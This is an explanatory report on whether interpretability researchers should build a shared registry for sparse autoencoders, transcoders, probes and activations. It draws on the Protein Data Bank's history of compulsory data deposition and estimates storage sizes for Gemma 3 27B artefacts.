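# Registries for sharing model weights and interpretability artefacts

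## What interpretability research produces, and the case for a shared registry

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained artificial intelligence models. They produce papers, but also files such as small helper networks, lists of labelled model parts and diagrams of how a model arrived at one answer. Other researchers could build on these interpretability artefacts if they could find them, tell which model each one belongs to and count on them still being available in five years. One proposed way to make that possible is a shared registry, a public index with a permanent record for each model and artefact.

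### Weights and activations

A language model is a very long calculation. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, the last of which gives a probability for every possible next token. The model's weights are numbers learned in training. Together with the architecture (the layout of the calculation), they determine what the model computes, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input, and they change with every word. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models has 27 billion weights. Anyone who downloads them can produce the model's activations on any text, but someone who only has a chat window can't see the weights or the activations.

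Most current language models are transformers. In a transformer each token carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms what is there at each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ does this:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

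The list at any point is therefore the sum of everything the layers have added so far. This lets researchers analyse a transformer one contribution at a time, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which researchers break a network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal, starting again if it fails. Choosing the parts is difficult because single neurons, the obvious candidates, tend to respond to several unrelated things. A neuron here is one number in one of these lists. A common explanation is that a model represents far more concepts than it has numbers available, so it stores them as overlapping directions, where a direction is a fixed pattern across the whole list. Barez and colleagues stress that this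 is still a hypothesis for large language models, but it motivates the sparse autoencoder, which has become a standard tool.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few active latents. Researchers record the activations at one place in the model over a large amount of text and train the SAE to reproduce them. Write x for one such activation. The SAE computes

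f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list f has one entry per latent, and usually several times as many entries as x. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the reconstruction x̂ adds up these directions, each multiplied by the size of its latent, plus the constant b_dec. The two matrices and the two constants are the SAE's own weights, and they are what a researcher shares. In the original version, training makes the following as small as possible on average:

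‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets its strength. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Researchers also fix each column of W_dec at length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging the columns, without making f any sparser.

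In a small example, each activation has two numbers, and the SAE has three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no constants. The activation (3, 4) equals three of the first direction plus four of the second, but it also equals five of the third, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The reconstruction error is zero both ways, but the penalty is 7λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so the second, which has only one active latent, is the better description.

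Getting the encoder to output that description takes more care. Suppose W_enc takes the dot product of the activation with each of the same three directions. The scores are 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. ReLU removes only negative numbers, so all three latents stay active and the reconstruction is (6, 8), twice too large. If the encoder instead sets every score up to a threshold of 4.5 to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, then f = (0, 0, 5) and the reconstruction is (3, 4). JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold of this kind for each latent. Top-k SAEs keep the k largest scores, and k = 1 gives the same answer here.

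These variants also avoid shrinkage, a side effect of the penalty that makes active latents smaller than they should be. If only the third latent is active, at size a, the quantity to minimise is (5 − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent settles at 4.5 instead of the correct 5.

Latents start out unlabelled. To interpret one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, and a person or a language model writes a label for what those passages have in common. The label may be wrong. A latent is called a feature when someone takes it to represent a concept.

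### Other artefacts

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a model component's output, usually an MLP's, from that component's input. Its latents therefore describe a step of the computation, while an SAE's latents describe a state.

A probe is a small classifier, often a single linear layer, that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information.

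A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to shift its behaviour. They often compute it by subtracting the average activation on examples of unwanted behaviour from the average on examples of wanted behaviour.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which latents influenced which others, and which influenced the output, on one prompt. A typical graph uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers.

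The files differ enormously in size. A steering vector is one list of numbers. At the other end, Gemma Scope 2, a collection that Google released in December 2025, contains SAEs and transcoders trained on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion weights (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). According to Google DeepMind (2025), the work involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. A trillion parameters at four bytes each take up only four terabytes, so nearly all of the stored data must have been working material, presumably saved activations.

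Interpretability artefacts depend on one another. An attribution graph refers to latents by their numbers in a specific transcoder, which was trained on a specific version of a model. Without that transcoder, readers can't tell what the numbers refer to.

### Archives and registries

Proposals for sharing this material tend to conflate archives with registries. An archive stores the files and commits to preserving them. A registry is an index of permanent, citable records, each identifying an item, the model or data it came from and where its files are. One organisation can run both, but a registry needs much less storage because each record takes a few kilobytes, whatever the size of the item it describes.

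Separating records from files matters most for things that a registry is not allowed to host. The registry can still list an SAE trained on a closed model, one whose developer does not release the weights, or a fine-tuned model whose licence forbids anyone else to distribute copies. If an author withdraws a file, the record can stay up with a note of the withdrawal, so that a reader who follows an old citation finds an explanation instead of a dead link. But a registry cannot prevent loss by itself. If the only copy of an SAE is on a student's server and that server is shut down, the SAE is lost even though its record remains.

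### The case for a registry

Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for Model Science* that findings about how particular models work are scattered across papers, blog posts and companies' internal documents, and should be collected in a shared repository. For example, a detailed analysis of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, appeared as a paper, while a comparable study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared as a blog post. They also argue that when a team discovers that certain components of a model encode a geographic bias, the news rarely reaches people who work on related models. This is an observation by experienced researchers rather than a measurement, but it seems plausible.

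*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) finds the same disorder in the discussion around papers. Failed replications, small corrections and negative results end up in chat servers and social media threads, where they are hard to find and an owner can delete them. The paper's main example is a pair of peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. It took a third paper, in 2025, to establish that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. This example supports better record-keeping more strongly than it supports file sharing, because public copies of every network would not have settled the matter unless the records also stated how each team had run its tests.

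A shared registry could also keep researchers from paying to produce the same artefact twice because they couldn't find the first one or didn't trust it. Some artefacts are expensive. Barez and colleagues give a figure of about 3,844 hours on H100 chips, a type of Nvidia data-centre processor, for one set of cross-layer transcoders covering Gemma 2's 9-billion-weight model. At three dollars an hour, that would be about $11,500, which is a lot for a doctoral student, though not for a large company. The cost climbs steeply with model size, since doubling the number of layers nearly quadruples the number of parameters to train.

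It is harder to say how often teams needlessly train SAEs that already exist. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains new SAEs on Gemma 2 and on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, although public ones exist for both. The study covers ten models and applies one standard recipe to them, with 64 active latents and a dictionary four times the length of the activation. SAEs collected from several groups, each with its own recipe, would have made the models harder to compare. A perfect registry would probably not have saved that team any work, so a count of repeated training runs would overstate the waste if it included cases like this.

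A better argument is that retraining does not recover a lost SAE. Barez and colleagues report that when the same SAE is trained twice on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match, with rare features varying most. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of data instead in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained four kinds of SAE on three language models, using from 5 million tokens to a reference run of 500 million, and checked how well each SAE worked and whether its features matched one to one. For one kind of SAE on the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 model, the share of strictly matched features was 2% at 5 million tokens and only 29% at 50 million. So if a paper reports that latent 11,203 responds to flattery, a reader who wants to check the claim needs the original SAE file, because a new SAE of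 equal quality may have no such latent.

The same experiments weaken the argument that sharing SAEs saves the expense of retraining them. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that SAE training can often use far less data when the goal is modest, and someone who just needs a working SAE may find it easier to train one than to search for one. Some features would not have appeared from a different random start, and the reason to preserve them has to be that published claims already rest on them. That is a strong reason to keep the artefacts behind papers, but a much weaker reason to keep every SAE that anyone trains.

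### The case against

Standards work best for things that change slowly, and interpretability methods have changed quickly. Since 2023 researchers have gone from the penalty-based SAE to gated, JumpReLU, top-k and batch top-k versions, and on to transcoders, cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders (which read several layers, or several models, at once). Barez and colleagues find that researchers produce new designs faster than anyone can properly study the old ones, and that there is no standard way to evaluate the results. A registry designed around the SAE of 2023 would have needed rebuilding several times by now.

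Lan and colleagues, who want shared guidelines for experiments, answer two forms of this objection. When people say it is too early, they reply that the literature may become too large and varied to organise if the field waits. When people say the field moves too fast, they reply that general techniques last even when tools do not. Their example is activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. This second reply works better for guidelines than for files, because the objects that people would deposit keep changing even though patching has lasted.

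A registry can avoid some of the problem by requiring little information. A record listing the artefact's name, the exact model it was derived from, its creators and the location of its files would have worked for an SAE in 2023 and would work for a crosscoder now. The objection applies much more strongly to common file formats and quality scores.

The other doubt is whether researchers lack anything a registry would provide. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) used existing SAEs for GPT-2 from a public software library and for Gemma 2 from Google's Gemma Scope release, and trained new ones only for the pruned models in its comparison. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models from 2025 work by Michael Hanna and colleagues. Neither study needed a registry, though the second is weaker evidence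 because Hanna is also its lead author and hardly had to search for the files. Free hubs also offer much more than storage. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, visitors can search, test and download features, explanations and attribution graphs. Biecek and colleagues anticipate the objection that the pieces of their own, much broader programme already exist, and they concede that this is "partially correct".

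These successes show that well-known artefacts for popular models spread without central help. They are poor evidence about less prominent ones, because a researcher who gives up after failing to find an SAE doesn't publish a paper about it. Reuse this year also doesn't guarantee that the same link will lead to the same file in ten years.

Much of the disagreement is about how researchers would behave. They might not deposit anything unless required to, and their records might make no sense to people using later methods. Interpretability is too young a field to have evidence on either point, but structural biology has plenty, because its Protein Data Bank has taken deposits for over fifty years.

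## How structural biology made data deposition compulsory

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. It opened in 1971 with seven structures and now holds more than 260,000, according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026). Deposition was voluntary for almost twenty years, and the staff had to ask authors for their data. Journals and funders then began to require deposition, and today hardly any journal will publish a new protein structure unless the authors deposit it.

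### Coordinates and the evidence for them

Most structures in the PDB come from X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it and measure the brightness of the spots that the scattered X-rays make on a detector. Crystallographers call the processed measurements structure factors. From these and some further information, they calculate a map of where the electrons are, and then they fit atoms into the map. The result is a table of each atom's coordinates.

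The table is an interpretation and can be wrong. In *The PDB and the ribosome* (2021), the biochemist Peter Moore points out that what biologists call a structure is a model that accounts for the data of one experiment. A computer can use the model to calculate the spots that the crystal should have produced, so anyone with both the coordinates and the structure factors can check one against the other. Someone with only the coordinates can use the model but can't properly test it. The campaign for compulsory deposition secured the coordinates first and the structure factors almost twenty years later.

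### Punched cards and letters

Before the PDB existed, journals would not print a table of a thousand atoms. A paper on a new protein structure gave some pictures and conclusions, and Moore remembers many such papers as "little more than victory announcements". Readers who wanted the coordinates had to ask for them, and might receive a box of punched cards or a magnetic tape in the post. Each card held the coordinates of one atom. Helen Berman, one of the PDB's founders, recalls in *The Protein Data Bank* (2008) that even myoglobin, a small protein, took more than 1,000 cards.

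Two Yale scientists, Fred Richards and Harold Wyckoff, tried another way. They published a spiral-bound book that described one protein in far more detail and included stereo pictures. It was meant to be the first volume of an atlas to which every group would contribute. Moore knows of only one other volume, and he suspects that other groups didn't want to spend the time.

In June 1971 leading protein crystallographers met at a symposium at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. Berman and other young crystallographers had been discussing a central data bank since the previous year, and they put the idea to Walter Hamilton, a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, who offered to host it there. Hamilton then went to England to see Olga Kennard, who already had an archive of small-molecule crystal structures in Cambridge, and she agreed to run the new archive jointly. *Nature New Biology* published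 the announcement in October.

The archive filled slowly. It had thirteen structures ready to distribute in 1974 and 23 at the start of 1976. Demand was already well ahead of supply, since the PDB had sent 375 data sets to 31 laboratories in a year. Tom Koetzle, who took over when Hamilton died in 1973, wrote to crystallographers about the archive. When a paper reported a new structure, the staff wrote or telephoned to ask its authors for the coordinates. This was feasible only because the field was so small that they knew nearly everyone in it.

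### The petition and the 1989 policy

During the 1980s, gene cloning, stronger X-ray sources and faster computers made structures much easier to solve, and biologists outside crystallography increasingly wanted to use them. Some crystallographers decided that requests for deposition were no longer enough. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals in favour of deposition, and Richards circulated a petition that almost 200 colleagues signed, according to *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020). Several committees, including one at the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), spent years working out what a deposit should contain and when authors should have to make it.

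The outcome was the IUCr's *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989). Authors who published a structure were to deposit its coordinates and structure factors together, and to state in the paper that they had done so. They could ask for a delay before public release, called a hold period, of up to one year for coordinates and four years for structure factors.

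The hold periods were a compromise. Crystallographers worried that early results might be wrong in detail, and they wanted time to finish analysing data that had taken them years to produce. The IUCr accepted these reasons but saw a risk that authors with unlimited control over their data would eventually lose it. Immediate deposit with delayed release preserved a copy in the archive and still gave the authors a head start on the analysis.

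The IUCr couldn't force other publishers to follow its policy, so it urged them to adopt it, and most eventually did. Baker and Saenger (1999), in *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data*, recall that few journals required any deposition before the policy, but ten years later almost all required at least the coordinates. In the early 1990s the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences became the first funder to require its grantees to deposit data, according to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014).

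The request for structure factors in the 1989 text is as plain as the request for coordinates, but in 1996 Baker, Blundell and colleagues, in *Deposition of macromolecular data*, described the IUCr's position on them as "recommended but not insisted on". Most depositors left them out during the PDB's first twenty years, even though the archive could take them from 1976. Terwilliger and Bricogne (2014), in *Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB*, explain that crystallographers regarded the measurements as a means to an end and almost superfluous once they had a model. Crystallographers also felt, according to the paper, that a structure belonged for some time to the people who had solved it, and that only they had the right to interpret it.

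### Enforcement and the dispute over holds

Journals did not always enforce the rules they had adopted. While the 1989 policy was in force, the crystallographer Alexander Wlodawer found papers without coordinates in *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry*. In *Making protein structure coordinates available*, he reports that he wrote to the editors of all four. The editors of *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry* replied and the missing coordinates became available, but the editors of *Cell* and *Nature* never answered. He also found 19 sets of coordinates on hold for a single protein, lysozyme, and asked what could justify that.

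In January 1998 he and five others made the argument in a letter to *Science*, *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data* (Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues, 1998). They explained that the one-year hold dated from a time when solving a structure rarely took less than a year. By 1998 it often did. Authors were still holding back nearly half of new entries, and the six proposed making coordinates public no later than the paper.

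Many crystallographers opposed ending the hold on coordinates. In a poll by *Nature Structural Biology*, 33% were against ending it, and Baker and Saenger, who both held senior posts at the IUCr, judged from their own consultations that the field was evenly split. One of their main worries was that companies, if they had to release data at once, might stop publishing structures or choose journals that required no deposit. Baker and Saenger thought that a complete archive with some entries temporarily closed was arguably worth more than an incomplete one.

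Holds were becoming less common even before the rule changed. The Protein Data Bank reported in its January 1999 newsletter that depositors requested them for about 20% of new entries, down from well over 75% a year earlier. The higher figure conflicts with the "nearly half" in the *Science* letter, so the two may have counted different things. According to the newsletter, holds fell because of a new procedure that let depositors check an entry online and have it released without waiting for the staff.

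In its *Guidelines for the deposition and release of macromolecular coordinate and experimental data* (2000), the IUCr settled on a maximum hold of six months for both kinds of data. It also told journals to withhold final acceptance until authors had supplied the PDB's entry codes. The second change was probably more important, because the 1989 policy only required authors to include a sentence in the paper, which they could write without depositing anything. Only the archive can issue an entry code, so asking for one gives editors a simple way to check that the data have been deposited.

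### Making the evidence compulsory

Some measurements had already been lost by then, and Baker and colleagues mention that numerous such losses were reported at a 1995 meeting in Calcutta. They wanted structure factors in the archive both to prevent further losses and because newer methods for checking a model needed them. The wwPDB, the international consortium that runs the archive, announced in its *2007 News* that it would require structure factors for every new crystal structure from 1 February 2008. Structures from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which uses the behaviour of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field to work out a molecule's structure, would need restraints, the limits on distances and angles that the experiment supplies.

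Compulsory deposition mostly confirmed what crystallographers already did. The RCSB PDB, the Protein Data Bank's US data centre, reported in *Depositing NMR Structures with ADIT-NMR* that 93.7% of crystal structures deposited in the first half of 2007 came with structure factors, but only 34.7% of NMR structures came with restraints. Both groups used the same archive, but the IUCr's guidelines had asked for structure factors since 1989 and did not mention restraints, which may explain part of the gap. The two methods also have different traditions and kinds of data.

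Many older structures had been deposited without the measurements needed to check them. Shortly before the requirement took effect, the archive had 30,057 structure-factor files for 40,855 X-ray entries, according to an RCSB PDB newsletter (2007), so about a quarter of those entries had no such file.

*Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) reports that 99.8% of the crystal structures submitted to the PDB from 2011 to 2013 included both the model and the experimental data. This figure covers only structures that reached the PDB, which by then required the data, so it doesn't measure the share of published structures that authors deposited.

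The same study gives better evidence of how authors behave by comparing deposit dates with the dates on which journals received and accepted the papers. In 2012 authors deposited after acceptance for only 205 of 6,003 papers, or 3.4%. But where the submission date was known, about a third of structures were deposited after the paper was submitted, and a quarter of the deposits made between submission and acceptance came in the last six days before acceptance. Many authors seem to have waited until the journal was about to insist on a deposit.

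The timing of deposition also varied by journal. Between 2000 and 2012, authors deposited after submission for 69% of the *Nature* papers in the study and 5% of those in *Proteins*, which explicitly asks authors to deposit when they submit the manuscript. Clear wording probably helped, but *Nature* also publishes more of the structures that several groups are racing to solve, and those groups have more reason to keep their data from competitors.

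### One deposit, step by step

A laboratory with a new crystal structure can first run its files through a public validation server, which gives it the same information it would get on depositing. It then uploads the coordinates, the structure factors and a description of the experiment through OneDep, a single website for all the PDB's data centres. OneDep assigns the deposit to a centre according to geography and workload. Software checks the protein's sequence, the organism it came from, any small molecules bound to it and the quality of the model, and produces a validation report that many journals ask for.

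A biocurator, a specialist employed by one of the data centres, reviews the entry and contacts the depositor about any problems. According to Chithari and colleagues, about 20 biocurators worldwide handled more than 20,000 new structures in 2025, or roughly four or five each per working day. The US centre alone received about 19,000 messages from depositors that year, about some 8,000 entries, and it has built a chatbot to answer routine questions.

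Each entry has an accession code, a short permanent identifier that depositors quote in their paper. The code for an early myoglobin structure, for example, is 1MBN. Depositors choose when the entry becomes public. In the first half of 2007, 63.8% chose to wait for publication of the paper, 18.3% set a date, and 17.9% allowed release as soon as processing was complete. Rules that the wwPDB announced in 2007 limit any hold to a year, even if the paper hasn't appeared.

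Depositors can also hide the protein's sequence until release, so that competitors don't learn what the depositors are working on. Joosten and colleagues found that about two thirds of entries awaiting release had hidden sequences in 2013. New entries come out together every Wednesday at midnight UTC, and anyone can then download and reuse them.

### Separate archives for separate kinds of data

The PDB holds only some of the data that structural biologists produce, and specialists built other archives for the kinds of data that came with other methods. In electron microscopy, for instance, researchers combine many images of frozen molecules into a three-dimensional density map, then fit atoms to it. The map goes to the Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB), the atomic model to the PDB, and the original images can go to a third archive, EMPIAR. The Biological Magnetic Resonance Data Bank (BMRB)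 takes NMR data, including chemical shifts, which are the frequencies at which particular nuclei respond.

The PDB's Japanese data centre has two smaller archives. XRDa stores the raw images from diffraction experiments, and BSM-Arc stores simulations and other computational data. *Protein Data Bank Japan* (Bekker, Nagao and colleagues, 2026) gives their sizes. The dates of the newer requirements come from the wwPDB's *2010 News* (2010) and *2016 News* (2016).

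| Archive | What it holds | Requirement or uptake |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | Atomic models, with structure factors for crystal structures | Structure factors compulsory since February 2008 |
| BMRB | NMR data | Chemical shifts compulsory for new NMR models since December 2010 |
| EMDB | Density maps from electron microscopy | Compulsory for new microscopy models since September 2016 |
| EMPIAR | Raw microscope images | Available for about 4% of the EMDB entries deposited from 2012 to 2020 |
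| XRDa | Raw diffraction images | 291 entries, 12.9 terabytes (May 2026) |
| BSM-Arc | Simulations and computational models | 72 entries, 61.8 terabytes (May 2026) |

Size is one reason for the split. An average XRDa entry contains about 44 gigabytes of raw images. In 2008 the whole PDB, in three file formats, took up about 70 gigabytes, less than two average XRDa entries.

OneDep handles deposits to the PDB, EMDB and BMRB, the three archives where deposition is compulsory, so a depositor can meet every requirement in one place. Depositing raw images is still mostly optional, and the 4% figure for EMPIAR suggests that few people deposit large files unless they have to. The figure doesn't isolate the effect of compulsion, though, because raw images are also much harder to upload than a density map.

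### Models computed by AI

In 2022 the US data centre's website, RCSB.org, began to show protein structures that AI systems had predicted from sequences. It now offers over a million of them (Vallat, Rose and colleagues, 2025, *RCSB Protein Data Bank*). Biologists can at least find a prediction when a protein has no experimental structure, and the site can show the two side by side when both exist.

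The predictions come from two collections outside the PDB archive, AlphaFold DB and ModelArchive. The website counts them separately and marks them with a light-blue computer monitor, while experimental structures get a dark-blue flask. The labels matter because predictions have no measurements of their own to be checked against, and they outnumber experimental structures on the site by about four to one. Without labels, a user could easily mistake one for the other. Moore warns that every atomic model looks equally authoritative on a screen. He was writing about experimental models with weak data behind them, which he would rather keep in a separate database, but predictions raise the same problem.

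Labels work only if depositors describe their methods correctly. Since 2024 the PDB has held integrative structures, which combine several kinds of evidence and have their own icon. Vallat and colleagues used a language model to read papers from 2023 about lower-resolution microscopy structures in the archive. They estimate that roughly a quarter of such structures are mislabelled integrative structures, though they acknowledge the figure may be too high.

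### Why deposition became normal

The archive grew from 507 structures at the end of 1990 to 13,589 at the end of 2000, but the mandates don't explain that growth. *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank* lists five technical advances that made crystallography much faster in the same decade, so there would have been far more structures to deposit under any rules. The remaining question is why nearly all the people who solved structures came to deposit their data.

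Journals deserve much of the credit because they could require an entry code before publishing a paper. The best evidence of their influence is the rush of deposits just before acceptance. AI conferences could set the same condition for academic papers, but companies can publish on their own blogs without outside approval. Baker and Saenger feared that industrial crystallographers would escape the deposition requirement in much the same way.

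It also helped that crystallographers agreed on what to deposit. Every successful project ended with a table of atoms and a set of measurements, and even then the committees needed several years to settle the details. Each later method, such as NMR or electron microscopy, had to go through its own version of this process. The EMDB, which archives electron microscopy maps, had been open for fourteen years before depositing them became compulsory. Interpretability researchers have not yet agreed on what to deposit for SAEs, transcoders, probes or attribution graphs.

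Public money paid for the archive and much of the research, so funders could attach conditions to their grants, and campaigners could argue that taxpayers had already paid for the data. Wlodawer conceded that commercial secrecy might be a valid reason for a hold on releasing the data when a company had paid for the work. Companies produce many of the most expensive interpretability artefacts, and the taxpayer argument is much weaker for those.

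Pressure to deposit data also came from outside structural biology. In *Deposition of structural data redux* (2008), Wlodawer observes that the main users of coordinates are experts in other fields, not structural biologists. They wanted the data and had no structures of their own to protect. Interpretability has few such users so far, since most people who download an SAE are interpretability researchers.

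The PDB's history offers more encouraging evidence that old deposits can stay useful when methods change. Terwilliger and Bricogne describe how the structure factors in the archive let programmers test new software on large collections of data instead of a few sets from their own laboratories. The better software can then produce better models from the old measurements. Coordinates alone would not have made this possible, because they preserve only each laboratory's first interpretation of its measurements.

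Moore recalls that a colleague, Thomas Steitz, used to say the best record of a crystal's structure was the crystal itself, since a competent laboratory could grow another and measure it again. Retraining, by contrast, doesn't recover a lost SAE.

Eighteen years passed between the PDB's opening and the IUCr's policy, and another nineteen before structure factors became compulsory. A new registry could save some of that time by copying the later rules, especially the requirement for an entry code before acceptance. The early voluntary years were still useful, because by 1989 the IUCr could tell authors to send their data to an archive that had been handling deposits since the 1970s.

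## Deciding what to store, and where it is kept now

Whoever builds a registry has to decide which files to store, which to describe only, and which to replace with instructions for regenerating them. The choice for each kind of file depends on who would use it, how large it is and whether anyone could regenerate it. Size is mainly a problem for saved activations, since most other interpretability artefacts for a mid-sized model would fit on a laptop.

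### The storage sum for a 27-billion-weight model

Gemma 3 27B is a convenient example because Google has published SAEs for every layer. The configuration file for the chat version, *gemma-3-27b-it*, lists 62 layers and a residual stream width of 5,376 numbers per token. It also specifies bfloat16, which uses two bytes per number, so the 27 billion weights take 54 gigabytes.

One activation from the residual stream takes 5,376 × 2 = 10,752 bytes. The model produces one for every token at every hook point, which is a named place in a model where researchers read or change activations. For a billion tokens of text:

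10,752 bytes × 1,000,000,000 = 10.752 terabytes at one hook point

10.752 terabytes × 62 = 667 terabytes at one hook point in every layer

An SAE with 16,384 latents has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix, each with 16,384 × 5,376 numbers. Together they hold about 176 million numbers, or 0.35 gigabytes at two bytes each. Some developers use four bytes per number, which doubles the size. The SAE in Neuronpedia's *10-GEMMASCOPE-MLP-16K*, made for the older Gemma 2 9B, is stored this way.

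The same arithmetic gives sizes for other files that someone might want to deposit for Gemma 3 27B:

| Item | Numbers to store | Size at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector or linear probe | 5,376 | 11 kilobytes |
| SAE with 16,384 latents | 176 million | 0.35 gigabytes |
| SAE with about a million latents | 11 billion | 23 gigabytes |
| Final weights | 27 billion | 54 gigabytes |
| Cross-layer transcoder with 16,384 latents per layer | 177 billion | 355 gigabytes |
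| 100 training checkpoints | 2.7 trillion | 5.4 terabytes |
| Activations for a billion tokens, one hook point | 5.4 trillion | 10.8 terabytes |
| Activations for a billion tokens, one hook point in every layer | 333 trillion | 667 terabytes |

The cross-layer transcoder is bigger than the model because its latents write to their own layer and all later ones. Latents in the first layer need 62 decoder matrices, those in the second need 61, and so on down to one in the last layer, for a total of 1,953.

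### Weights and checkpoints

Researchers need a model's final weights to test an SAE, recompute an activation or repeat a steering experiment. Outsiders can't regenerate the weights because they would need the developer's training text and computers. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) studied an OLMo model because its training text is public, which they note is not true of most other open-weight models.

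Somebody therefore has to keep the weights, but it needn't be the registry. Developers already publish them on large hubs, and popular models exist in many copies. Duplicating three million models at just one gigabyte each would take three petabytes. It makes more sense for a registry to copy only models that published findings depend on and that are at risk of disappearing, such as a fine-tuned model in a student's account.

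Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers use them to find when a feature or an ability first appears. Each one is as large as the final model, and the only way to regenerate it is to repeat the training. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the optimiser's state, and Adam, a very common optimiser, keeps two further numbers for every weight. For most models, a registry can only link to the checkpoints the developer has released. If it has to choose which to copy, a few dozen without the optimiser's state would serve most interpretability work.

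### Activations

With saved activations, a researcher can train an SAE or a probe without running the model. But anyone with the weights and the text can recompute the activations, which at this scale is often cheaper than storing them.

The interpretability company Goodfire has collected activations from a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, activations from a single layer over three billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten such machines needed six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. At $3 per GPU-hour, recomputing the activations costs about $1,400. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping them costs $660 a month, which exceeds the cost of recomputing them after a little over two months.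 Downloading them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three days, while a single eight-GPU machine could recompute them in two and a half.

These figures depend on software that few groups have. Goodfire had to modify an inference server (a program that runs large models fast) and estimates that a simpler method would have taken close to a week on the same hardware. Groups without a large cluster would still find saved activations convenient, especially for small models.

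A recipe for activations also has to be more exact than a typical methods section. Gerstner and Schütze began every text with an end-of-text token, which is the default in TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, but not in Hugging Face's software. They also cut off each text at 1,024 tokens. A second team that didn't know about either choice would get different numbers from the same model and documents. Software errors can also cause differences. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) describes checking a new program for reading activations against existing ones on more than 50 models, and finding that several of the existing programs gave incorrect outputs.

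The recipe should therefore specify the exact weights, the text and its order, the tokenisation, the hook point, the numerical precision and the software version. The depositor could also include the activations for the first 1,000 tokens, so that anyone who follows the recipe can check their own results against them. For one hook point of Gemma 3 27B, this sample takes 11 megabytes.

The PDB made structure factors compulsory because only a laboratory with another crystal could measure them again. Steitz remarked that the best record of a crystal's structure is the crystal itself. For activations, the weights play the role of the crystal, and anyone can copy the weights of an open model, so the PDB's argument for keeping measurements is much weaker for these models. It still applies when the model is closed and its developer may retire it, or when the text is private, because saved activations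 may then be the only evidence that outsiders can examine.

Collections of raw diffraction images are closer in size to activation datasets. XRDa, the Japanese archive for these images, held 12.9 terabytes in May 2026, and a deposit of activations for a billion tokens at one hook point would nearly double that.

### Summaries of activations

GLUScope stores a summary of each neuron's activations, a compromise between keeping all of them and keeping none. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B-0424 on 45,734 texts, about 20 million tokens, and summarised every neuron in the model's MLPs. Each neuron multiplies two numbers, which they call gate and in, after passing the gate number through a smooth function. Each number can be positive or negative, so there are four sign combinations. For each combination, the dataset records how often it occurred, the averages of four quantities, and the 16 most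 extreme values of each quantity with the indices of the texts where they appeared. This gives 256 examples per neuron instead of about 20 million activations.

For example, one neuron in the last layer has output weights that push the model towards the word "again". When gate and in are both negative, which happens 17% of the time, the strongest examples are mostly places where "again" is a likely next word, such as after "once". The other three combinations show either no obvious pattern or one that has little to do with "again". Older tools recorded only the largest activations overall, which, according to the paper, would not have revealed the pattern.

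Summaries in general have this weakness, because whoever makes one has to guess which questions other people will ask. The designers of the older tools had simpler neurons in mind, so they had no reason to separate the four cases. A summary is worth keeping because it is small and saves people from running the model, but it should come with instructions for producing it, so that others can compute something else.

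### SAEs and transcoders

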